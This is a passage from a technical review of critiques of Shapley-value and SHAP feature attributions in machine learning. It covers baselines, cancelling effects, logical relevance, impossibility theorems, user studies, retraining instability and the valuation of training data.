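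Part of the problem may be that Shapley values compare a prediction with an average. If a lender's model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and it approves half of all applicants, the average output is 0.5, which no applicant receives. Merrick and Taly proposed comparing a person with chosen reference cases instead, such as approved applicants. Kumar and colleagues reply that the resulting Shapley values still don't correspond to actions, because each one averages a feature's marginal contributions, and the effect of changing only that feature is just one of them.

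Suppose a lender approves people only if their income and credit history are both good. A rejected applicant has neither, and the reference applicant has both. Improving either feature alone would not change the decision, but each gets a Shapley value of −1/2, which suggests that fixing one would get the applicant halfway to approval.

Averaging may also be a poor match for how people explain things to each other. Kumar and colleagues draw on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people select a few causes instead of listing all of them. They borrow the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle species that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. Lipton argued that people prefer to explain long wings by the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is, even if they know which mutation the beetle has. If the baseline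 is an ordinary beetle at an ordinary temperature, Shapley's rule gives the temperature and the mutation 1/2 each when the beetle has one mutation. When it has both, the temperature gets 2/3, as in the glove game. The preferred cause can therefore get the largest share, but the mutations always get some of the credit too.

### Effects that cancel

A feature can receive a share of zero even though the prediction depends on it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a small regression tree with two yes-or-no features, where all four inputs are equally likely. If $x_1=1$, the output is 1. If $x_1=0$, the output is 3/2 when $x_2=1$ and −1/2 when $x_2=0$. The input to explain is (1,1), and its output is 1.

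Only a change in $x_1$ can alter this output, because $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ is 1. The average output is 3/4. Adding $x_1$ first raises it to 1, a contribution of +1/4. Adding $x_2$ first raises it to 5/4, and adding $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, a contribution of −1/4. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore zero, and $x_2$ gets the whole difference of 1/4 between this output and the average.

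Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trace such cancellation to the value function for single predictions, which can fall when a feature joins a coalition. But knowing one more feature never reduces explained variance, so no contribution to it is negative and nothing can cancel. They therefore consider Shapley values better founded for a whole dataset than for a single prediction.

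The SHAP interaction values of Lundberg, Erion and Lee recover some of the lost information within the Shapley framework by splitting the zero for $x_1$ into a main effect of +1/4 and an interaction of −1/4. Someone who sees only one number per feature would still overlook $x_1$.

Amoukou and Brunel also object that the shares for one prediction depend on parts of the model that the prediction doesn't use. Suppose a pricing model has one formula for households and another for businesses, all features are independent, and half of the customers are businesses. The business formula includes 4 times the number of delivery sites. The household formula doesn't include that number, but the number still affects a household's explanation, because the value function averages over both formulas in the orders where the number of sites is added before the type of customer. If the household's record has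 1 more site than the average, this feature gets a share of 1.

Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound explanation should give this feature zero. Their method measures how much each feature helps predict each record's outcome by comparing a model trained on all features with one trained without that feature. It then groups records with similar results and explains a prediction by the average importance in its group. Whether the share of 1 is a mistake depends on what it is meant to explain. It is odd as an account of how the household formula produced the price. But the Shapley value explains the gap between this price and the average over all customers, and the business formula applies to half of them.

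### Importance without the submodels

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, criticise the axioms from a statistician's point of view. They consider a feature's importance across a whole population, and compare the Shapley value with a simpler measure called LOCO ("Leave Out COvariates"). LOCO is the increase in prediction error when one refits the model without the feature. If the value function is based on prediction error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values over all submodels, the models that use only some of the features.

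They see little reason for that averaging. Most submodels leave out so many features that they predict badly, so it is unclear why an importance measure should have to behave well on them. They also question the efficiency axiom, since importance may not add up when features interact. They find the result hard to interpret, because nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means or whether a feature with ten times the value is ten times as important. LOCO has a plain meaning and requires only one extra model per feature, while accurate Shapley values can require thousands of refits on a large dataset.

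Some researchers have recommended the Shapley value for correlated features because it shares credit among them. Verdinelli and Wasserman test this on a linear model in which the outcome is $\beta X_1+\gamma X_2+\dots+\gamma X_d$ plus noise. The table gives the importance of $X_1$ in their four cases, calculated for ten features that each have a variance of 1, with whichever of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ isn't zero set to 1.

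| Case | LOCO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Only $X_1$ matters, features independent | 1 | 1 |
| Only $X_1$ matters, all features identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| All except $X_1$ matter, features independent | 0 | 0 |
| All except $X_1$ matter, all features identical | 0 | 8.1 |

In the last case the outcome doesn't depend on $X_1$, yet $X_1$ gets a tenth of the total explained variance of 81. Verdinelli and Wasserman's general formula for this case, $\gamma^2d^2$, gives 100, which is more than all ten features explain together. In the second case both measures make $X_1$ look unimportant. LOCO arguably does worse there, since it gives zero to all ten features, while the Shapley values add up to what the features explain.

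Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own:

- Functional dependence: a feature's importance is zero exactly when the best possible prediction doesn't depend on it.
- Freedom from correlation: importance may not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, a feature's importance is its squared coefficient.

They call the third axiom debatable and say their main conclusions don't need it. The Shapley value violates the first two. A modified LOCO, defined as the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the other features, satisfies all three. In the table it would give 1, 1, 0 and 0.

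This modified measure shares the interventional rule's weakness of depending on the model's outputs for unrealistic mixtures of records. In one simulation, a second feature was about three times the square of the first, so almost all such mixtures were unrealistic, and the modified measure came out far too low. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the compromise of dividing ordinary LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. The result agrees with the squared coefficient in linear models, but in general it still depends on correlations.

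### Choosing which features to keep

Analysts often use importance scores to decide which features to keep, and the way the Shapley value shares credit can mislead them. Suppose the outcome is $2A+C$, where $A$ and $C$ are independent and each has a variance of 1, and the dataset also contains $B$, a copy of $A$. Of the total explained variance of 5, $A$ and $B$ get 2 each and $C$ gets 1. An analyst who keeps the two features with the highest scores will choose $A$ and $B$, which together explain 4, whereas $A$ and $C$ would explain all 5.

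Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, want to bring importance measures closer to statistical selection methods. They propose one minimal axiom, under which a feature's importance should be zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. The Shapley value violates this axiom in their example, where two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depends only on the first. When they fitted boosted trees to 10,000 records in each of 100 repetitions, the second feature got a clearly nonzero score. In theory, its share of the explained variance is half the squared correlation, or 18%.

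A scientist searching for the causes of a disease might count the second feature as a false discovery. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues don't accept Verdinelli and Wasserman's demand that importance should ignore correlation. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area, for instance, carry much of the same information about its price. Reducing the importance of both would suit someone who wants to know what each feature contributes uniquely, but not someone who cares only about how useful they are as predictors.

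Their axiom isn't enough to choose features either. In the example with the copy, $A$ and $B$ each add no information once the other is known, so both get zero. An analyst who drops every feature with a score of zero would keep only $C$, which explains 1 of the 5. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and advise removing duplicates first.

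### A feature that the prediction doesn't need

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang reject Shapley explanations on logical grounds, judging a feature by whether it is needed to guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a set of features as sufficient for a prediction if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it destroys the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

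Equivalently, a feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values someone could change to get a different output. Minimal again means that the set contains no smaller set that would also work. An irrelevant feature is therefore unnecessary both for guaranteeing the prediction and for changing it.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which we can treat as an alarm's switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds only if the switch is on and exactly one sensor is triggered. In the case to explain, the switch is on, no sensor is triggered, and the alarm is silent. The three untriggered sensors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, and no smaller set of features does. They form the only minimal sufficient set, so the switch is irrelevant.

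All 16 possible inputs are equally likely, and the alarm sounds for three of them, so the average output is 3/16. If we know that the switch is on, the average rises to 3/8. The table gives the average change in output when the switch or one of the sensors joins a coalition of each size.

| Features already present | Switch | Each sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1/12 |
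| 3 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.172 | −0.120 |

The switch has the largest score in absolute value, although flipping it would make no difference. Changing any single sensor would set off the alarm.

This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the switch changes the output for other inputs, such as those with one triggered sensor. The critics quote a claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The claim is true if "no influence" means that the feature never affects the value function, but many users probably take it to mean that the feature is irrelevant to this particular prediction, which would make the claim false.

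One could defend the scores by looking at their signs. The switch was on, which made an alarm more likely than average, and the quiet sensors lowered the likelihood by more than the switch raised it. This fairly describes how the case differs from an average one. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this defense and reject it, because the switch played no part in keeping the alarm silent and changing it could not have set the alarm off. They also found other functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

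### How often relevance and Shapley values disagree

To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 inputs, which makes 1,048,544 predictions. They computed exact Shapley values for every prediction, so none of the disagreements come from sampling error. The features were independent and all inputs equally likely, so the interventional and conditional rules agree.

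| Disagreement | Functions with at least one case | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the highest rank | 1.90% | 0.2% |

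The alarm example is of the last kind, which occurs in only 1,664 predictions, about one in 630. Small nonzero scores for irrelevant features are far more common, but they matter less to someone who looks only at the top of the ranking. A function is counted if even one of its 16 cases is bad, so the percentages of functions make the problem look more frequent than it is for individual predictions. The figures are also hard to apply to real models, because an exhaustive list contains many functions with no regular pattern, which training on real data may rarely produce.

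Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values, using models trained on six public datasets with yes-or-no features. The software ranked all the features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 predictions. This doesn't mean the rankings were usually far off, since a small error can swap two features with nearly equal scores. The mismatch is also a problem with the estimates, and a better estimator would still rank the switch highest.

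### Moving the fault to the value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", along with every tool based on them. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) narrowed this criticism in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, arguing that the fault lies solely in the value functions earlier researchers had used and that Shapley's formula can be kept. They propose several new value functions, some of which remove all the known disagreements between the scores and feature relevance.

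Some versions of the game draw on the logical idea of a sufficient set. In the simplest, a coalition is worth 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For models that output a number, the user can set a tolerance and count outputs within it as the same. The result is a voting game like the parliament example, where a coalition either has enough seats or doesn't.

In the alarm example, a coalition is worth 1 only if it contains all three sensors. Adding the switch never changes a coalition's worth, so the switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. In the regression tree where the effects of $x_1$ cancelled, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

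For every model, the new game gives irrelevant features zero and relevant features a positive share. A feature is irrelevant exactly when adding it never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, so irrelevant features are the dummies of the new game and the dummy axiom gives them zero. A sufficient coalition stays sufficient when another feature joins, so no contribution is negative and none can cancel. Every relevant feature makes a coalition sufficient in at least one order, so its share is positive.

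The repair needs the guarantee. Suppose a coalition's worth were instead how often the model gives the same output as in the case being explained. In the alarm example, the frequency of silence is 1 minus the frequency of an alarm, so all the scores would change sign and the switch would still rank highest.

A repaired score may also be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva warned in 2023 that it was unlikely to be fast to compute for one large class of logical circuits, although ordinary Shapley values for that class take only polynomial time. If the score is zero exactly for irrelevant features, computing it also determines which features are relevant. Deciding relevance is NP-complete for these circuits, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the score would exist only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The argument doesn't apply to decision trees, for which relevance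 is easy to decide. Létoffé and colleagues identify some families of models for which the new scores are tractable. They also describe a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the disagreements with almost no loss of speed.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues also define sufficient sets on a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, so that an analyst doesn't need a logical description of the model. The guarantee then covers only the sampled inputs and may not hold for a new one.

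### What a guarantee leaves out

The repair makes the scores agree with relevance, but relevance is only one of several notions of importance. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote other statisticians' warning that there is "no ground truth for variable importance", only definitions with different tradeoffs. Logical relevance depends on what is possible, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs 1 whenever the first is "yes", unless the other 19 are all "yes". For an input where only the first is "yes", all 20 features are relevant, because fixing the first at "yes" guarantees the output only if at least one of the others is fixed at "no". If the features are independent and each is "yes" half the time, the exception occurs in about one of every half a million inputs where the first is "yes", so most people would say the first feature explains the prediction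 almost entirely.

The new game partly reflects this, giving the first feature 19/20 and dividing the remaining 1/20 among the others. But those shares would be the same if the exception were common, because the value function doesn't depend on probabilities.

A guarantee over all possible inputs also covers unrealistic ones. If a model behaves strangely only for pregnant men, a feature can be relevant to a real person's prediction just because it helps rule that case out. Supporters of the conditional rule would object to this for the same reason they object to the interventional rule.

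The repaired scores also lose much of what made additive shares useful to an auditor. They add up to 1, the value assigned to having a guarantee, instead of to the gap between a prediction and the average. A bank could no longer report that debt raised an applicant's risk score by 30 points and income lowered it by 12. It could report only how much each feature helps to secure the decision, as a number that is never negative.

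Every axiom holds in the repaired game, as it did in the original, so the logical critique is another argument about what $v$ should be. The objections of Kumar and colleagues are harder to answer this way. In their single-feature example, a coalition that contains $x$ always guarantees the score and the empty coalition never does. The repaired share of $x$ is therefore 1 for everyone, and the people at 0, 1 and 2 still can't tell from it whether to raise or lower $x$.

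## Whether Shapley attributions tell a user how a model will behave

In Kumar and colleagues' single-feature example, a person at the peak of the parabola gets a large positive share for $x$, although raising $x$ would lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. If a user knows only that the model belongs to a moderately flexible class, such as neural networks, then inferring its behaviour near an input from SHAP values may be no better than guessing.

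### An explanation as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat a user's yes-or-no question about a model as a hypothesis test. For example, a rejected applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the score, or a doctor may ask whether a diagnosis depends on a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. The user picks an answer by applying a rule to the attributions. The rule might be "if income has a positive attribution, raising it helps", but it can also combine all the attributions or involve a coin toss.

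Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the true answer is no. Someone who ignores the explanation and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two numbers add up to 1, so an informative rule needs a higher total. The theorem says that for every rule

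$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering correctly across all models for which the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the lowest such probability across all models for which it is no.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are linear and complete (completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom), including interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The proof uses linearity for models that add up functions of single features. In these models, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

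The class of models must also be rich enough that one can change a model's behaviour away from the input without changing it near the input. Piecewise linear functions allow this, and many neural networks compute such functions. Finally, the baseline distribution must put some probability outside the neighbourhood in question, as a distribution over the records in a dataset almost always does.

### Opposite slopes, equal shares

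Two made-up models that score applicants on income alone show how the proof works. Both give an applicant who earns \$50,000 a score of 100. Between \$45,000 and \$55,000, each extra \$1,000 raises the score by 1 point in model A and lowers it by 1 point in model B. One-fifth of the background records lie in this range, spread evenly around \$50,000, so their average score is 100 in both models. If both models average 75 on the remaining records, the overall average is 80 and income's Shapley value for this applicant is +20 in both.

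The applicant sees that income's share is +20 and must decide whether earning more would help. Suppose the applicant answers yes to +20 with probability $s$. That answer is right for model A with probability $s$ and for model B with probability $1-s$, which is the bound in the theorem. Changing the scores far from \$50,000 can also produce any other share. If the distant records average 125 instead of 75, income's share becomes −20 in both models, even though neither model has changed near the applicant.

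In a model with many features, we can add for each feature $j$ a function that is zero near the applicant's value and equals a constant $c_j$ farther away, with a steep ramp in between. If a proportion $q_j$ of the records lies in the distant part and we ignore the ramp, the function averages $q_jc_j$. It depends only on feature $j$, so it lowers that feature's interventional share by $q_jc_j$ and leaves the other shares unchanged. By choosing the constants, we can give every feature any share without changing any prediction near the applicant. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have identical explanations, so no rule can tell them apart from their explanations alone.

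Shapley shares can fail to tell a user how a model will behave, largely because of completeness, the property that makes them attractive to auditors. Completeness requires an applicant's shares to sum to the model's output for that applicant minus its average output over the whole baseline distribution, so outputs for people very unlike the applicant affect the applicant's shares.

The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP. Under that rule, a function added for income also changes the shares of features correlated with income, which rules out adjusting the shares one at a time. But the two rules agree when a model has only one feature, so conditional SHAP can't distinguish models A and B either.

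### How often the sign misleads

Because a worst case may be very rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of polynomials. They proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time for this family, assuming the baseline distribution has a mean of zero.

Shapley values can mislead a user even when the model isn't contrived, as random quadratics show. Let $f(x)=ax+bx^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and let $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1 in the data. For a person with $x=1$, the Shapley value of $x$ is $a+b(1-1)=a$, while the slope is $a+2b$. A user who takes a positive Shapley value as a reason to raise $x$ is wrong whenever $a$ and $a+2b$ have opposite signs, which happens for 35% of these models. The rate is 11% for a person with $x=2$ and 56% for one with $x=0.5$, where the user would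 be right more often by doing the opposite.

The shares are more reliable as advice at $x=2$ because the part of the curve that determines the slope there also accounts for most of the gap from the average. Close to the average, the gap is small, and the shape of the curve elsewhere can easily determine its sign.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces networks that mislead in this way. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and examined 20 test inputs. One task was recourse, which means finding how to change a feature to get a better output. The other was detecting spurious features, which requires knowing whether the output responds to a feature at all near the input.

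The experiments turned each attribution into a yes-or-no answer by comparing it with a threshold, and plotted sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varied. Guessing produces a diagonal line in such a plot, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often lay close to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better. The theorem doesn't apply to these two methods because they aren't complete, and both are designed to describe the model near the input.

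These results matter because nobody built the networks to deceive. They don't establish a general error rate, since 20 inputs are few and the answer depends on the size of the change the user has in mind. Gradients can also give the wrong direction for a raise of \$10,000, because they describe an infinitesimal step. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero almost everywhere because the output is flat between splits.

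### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For the applicant, the lender can enter incomes of \$51,000, \$52,000 and so on and look at the scores. To test whether a feature matters near an input, an analyst can try random values in the neighbourhood. If 5% of these values noticeably change the output, the probability that 60 random trials miss all of them is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. By comparison, estimating the SHAP values of 30 features from 100 random orders takes 3,100 model runs.

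Changing a model's inputs and rerunning it shows only the effects of the changes someone thought to test. If an applicant has to improve both income and credit history to be approved, changing either one alone won't change the decision. The lender would have to test features together, and 30 features form 435 pairs. An attribution can at least suggest which features to test first. The applicant usually can't run the model, so the lender has to do the testing.

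The theorem is also weaker for users who know more about the model. For example, an applicant may know that the model is linear and that their income is 3 units below average. If income's interventional Shapley value is −12, its coefficient must be 4, so a higher income raises the score. If the applicant knows that the lender has constrained the model so that the score never falls as income rises, they know the direction of income's effect without any explanation.

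Defenders of SHAP can fairly say that its attributions were never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but this defence works only if readers of the charts know that. Several researchers have studied what those readers do.

### Studies of people using SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, published in 2019 by Hilde Weerts and two colleagues, was an early test. Their 159 participants judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct, sometimes with a SHAP explanation and sometimes without. The explanations affected how participants reasoned but didn't significantly improve their performance, and the model's confidence score remained their main source of evidence.

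In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who ought to be the best-prepared users. They watched 11 of them use the SHAP software and a tool for models that add up one curve per feature, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit co-written by several employees of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, is the most detailed comparison of Shapley rules. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a private set of card payments and four public datasets on maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Reviewers saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short reasons generated from them. They decided whether the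 case was a risk, stated their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

The team tested eight rules for absent features and varied nothing else between explanations. Participants saw some cases without an explanation and weren't told which rule produced each chart. Two of the rules haven't appeared in this form in earlier sections. The counterfactual rule takes absent values from altered versions of the case that would get a different output. The filtered rule takes them from records whose outputs fall in a chosen range, much as Merrick and Taly compared a rejected borrower with accepted ones.

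The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each rule with no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Rule for absent features | Correct decision | Rated clear | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 0.57* | 1.20 |
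| Baseline of average values | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49* |
| Even draws from the whole range | 0.84 | 0.79* | 1.02 |
| Interventional, whole records | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52* | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58* |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55* |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 0.68* | 1.30* |

No rule reliably made decisions more accurate, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. If a reviewer is right in 75% of cases without an explanation, the 95% interval for accuracy with the best rule is about 71% to 84%. Explanations didn't reduce the median review time either, and reviews took 16% longer with the zero baseline.

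Confidence rose clearly with four of the eight rules, so the abstract's claim that it rose "consistently" is too strong. The team sees a danger of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a warning sign of this bias. More direct evidence would be how often reviewers followed the model when it was wrong, and whether explanations increased that rate. The audit does show that reviewers were much less likely to be right on cases where the model's error was large.

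Reviewers found the explanations clearest when the value of each absent feature was drawn separately, although this rule produces the least realistic records of all the rules that sample from the data. The filtered rule's poor rating counts against contrastive explanations, but the test may have been unfair to them. Merrick and Taly wanted users to choose a contrast and keep it in mind, whereas these reviewers saw the same kind of chart under every rule. Someone who isn't told that a share is relative to accepted applicants can easily misread it.

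Another reason for caution is that the team trained neural networks to predict the shares, so that all the rules would be equally fast. For most rules, the network picked the same top feature as a careful KernelSHAP calculation in 80% to 90% of cases, but the figure was 63% for the conditional rule and 53% for the counterfactual rule. Some of what reviewers saw under those two names was therefore approximation error, and these are the rules with the largest effects on confidence.

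The audit's other main finding is that none of the automatic scores researchers use to compare explanations without human subjects was associated with higher clarity or confidence across cases. A deletion test, for example, removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The zero baseline did best on this test, but reviewers found it the most confusing. The filtered rule gave the most concentrated explanations, with most of the credit on a few features, and did best when features were added back instead of removed, but it had the second-worst rating for clarity. Across cases, more concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence.

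The audit doesn't directly test Bilodeau and colleagues' question, because reviewers had to judge the case, not predict the model's behavior. Someone could learn a lot about how a model works and still be no better at spotting fraud. To test the question directly, researchers would ask people what the model will do if a given input changes, then run the model to check their answers.

### When retraining changes the explanation

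A user may also want to know whether an explanation will still hold after the model is updated. Frye and colleagues' results suggest that it may not, since their two census networks agreed on nearly all predictions but differed in the share that interventional Shapley values assigned to sex. Training involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights or the records that each tree sees, so two runs can produce models that make nearly the same predictions but use the features differently.

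Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a score for this kind of stability. They change something that ought not to matter much, such as the random seed for training, and measure the average distance $\Delta$ between the old and new explanations. The score is

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

so an explanation that never moves scores 1. They apply the same formula to small changes in the input, redundant copies of features, and gradual shifts in the data. They report widespread instability in popular methods, including Shapley-based ones.

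A method can score a perfect 1 without explaining anything, by returning the same numbers for every input and model. Some of the best performers in the study were measures of statistical dependence between features and outputs, which Sengupta and colleagues describe as reference points that don't explain individual predictions. They intend the score to complement tests of accuracy, and it is useful only alongside them.

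### A claimed impossibility for correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. Their preprint concerns rankings of features by overall importance, for example by average absolute SHAP value. They want a ranking to meet three conditions:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
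- Stable: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: it has no ties. This is unrelated to the efficiency axiom.

They assume what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to the first and some other model gives more to the second. For example, one model might give more importance to income than to debt, and another more to debt than to income. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. If that ranking puts income first, it is unfaithful to the model that gives debt more importance.

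The argument is valid, but it doesn't need completeness. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, so no single ranking can be faithful to both, whether or not it allows ties. The claim that one can have any two of the three conditions is therefore wrong under these definitions. It would be right if faithfulness required only that a ranking never contradict the model, because a tie between income and debt would contradict neither model. Giving up completeness would then solve the problem.

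The theorem depends mostly on the Rashomon property, which as stated doesn't require the two models to be accurate. Caraker and colleagues try to derive this property for any data with correlated features and any training method that treats features alike. Their proof relies on each of two features being equally likely to rank higher. That is true if the features are interchangeable in the data, with the same distribution and the same relationship to the outcome, but correlated features need not be interchangeable. If an outcome equals $3A+B$ plus a little noise, and $A$ and $B$ have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, a linear regression on plenty of data will rank $A$ first almost every time.

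This weakens their leading example, a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. They say SHAP can rank each of these as the main factor in about half of 20 training runs. That could happen with particular data, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because the two features measure different things and may predict default to different degrees.

The claim that the ranking of two features is a coin flip is correct when the features are interchangeable. Each ranks higher in half of all training runs, so two independent runs disagree half the time. Caraker and colleagues observed disagreement 48% of the time on a breast-cancer dataset. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, which suggests that near-interchangeable features are common in practice.

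### How far apart the two features get

The size of the imbalance depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Whichever of two correlated features enters first takes up most of the information they share, leaving the other little to contribute. Under idealised assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the importance of the two features, where $\rho$ is their correlation. Their simulations show a much smaller effect. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was 1.99 for trees of depth 1, 1.30 for depth 3 and 1.90 for depth 6. They add a correction factor and describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

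In other models, the imbalance between the two features varies widely. A Lasso regression can drop one of them altogether, which makes the ratio infinite. In a random forest, the trees don't build on one another, so the imbalance averages out as the number of trees grows.

Conditional shares reduce the imbalance without removing it. For example, if two normally distributed features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a model outputs the first one, the average absolute interventional shares are 0.80 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The conditional shares are 0.50 and 0.36. If retraining produces a model that uses the second feature instead, the ranking flips under both rules, but the shares change much less under the conditional one. The conditional rule gives a tie for both models only when the features are exact copies.

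Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. The check confirms that their conclusions follow from their assumptions, but not that real training satisfies those assumptions or that the preprint's prose is accurate. For instance, they write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity to be incompatible. This is wrong, since SHAP has both properties. The theorem concerns how little methods with both properties may reveal about a model.

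### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different random seeds and averaging each feature's importance over them. They estimate that a pair of features requires $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is here the true difference between the features' average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. If $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, 25 models are enough.

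For interchangeable features, $\Delta$ is zero, and no number of models is enough to rank them. The two averages will still differ slightly by chance, and which one is larger will be as arbitrary as before. The analyst has to test whether the difference exceeds the noise and report a tie if it doesn't. With such a test, even on five models, a lender would know not to name income as the main factor when debt might rank first after the next training run.

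Averaging across models also changes what the explanation describes. The average shows what models trained on these data tend to rely on, which is useful to a scientist or to a lender that retrains every month. But a rejected applicant got a decision from one particular model. If that model relied on income and ignored debt, the average over 25 others may still show a tie between them, which would be wrong for this decision.

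## The case for Shapley values of training data

When the players are training examples, the analyst can remove some by retraining the model without them, which avoids the dispute over unrealistic inputs. The setting is also closer to Shapley's own, because people who supply data may want a share of the money a model earns. Supporters of Data Shapley argue that the axioms describe a fair way to divide that money, and that the same values can be used to decide which examples to credit, correct or throw away.

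### Paying for records

*Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) describes a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records. A buyer selects some of the patients, trains a model on their records and pays a sum that must be divided among the patients.

The axioms suit this purpose. Efficiency means the patients receive the whole payment. Symmetry means two patients with interchangeable records get the same amount, and the dummy axiom means a record that never changes a model's performance earns nothing. Additivity has a clear meaning for data, though Kumar and colleagues thought it had none for explanations. Performance on a test set is usually an average over test examples, so a record's value is the average of its values for each test example.

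The obvious alternative is the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in performance when the analyst removes one example and retrains. It fails when examples can replace each other. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a model classifies a test patient correctly if it was trained on either one. Removing one record changes nothing, so both score zero, and the buyer would owe nothing for data the model needs. The Shapley value gives each patient half the credit, because the record added first gets full credit and each record comes first in half of the possible orderings.

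Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, also reject leave-one-out as unfair, but the properties they list do not rule it out. They claim that only the Shapley value satisfies dummy, symmetry and additivity, up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out satisfies all three too, because an example that never changes performance scores zero, interchangeable examples score the same, and an example's score under the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its scores under each. Leave-one-out lacks efficiency, which Jia and colleagues include but Ghorbani and Zou omit. Dubey, Neyman and Weber showed that dropping efficiency leaves all the semivalues, which include leave-one-out.

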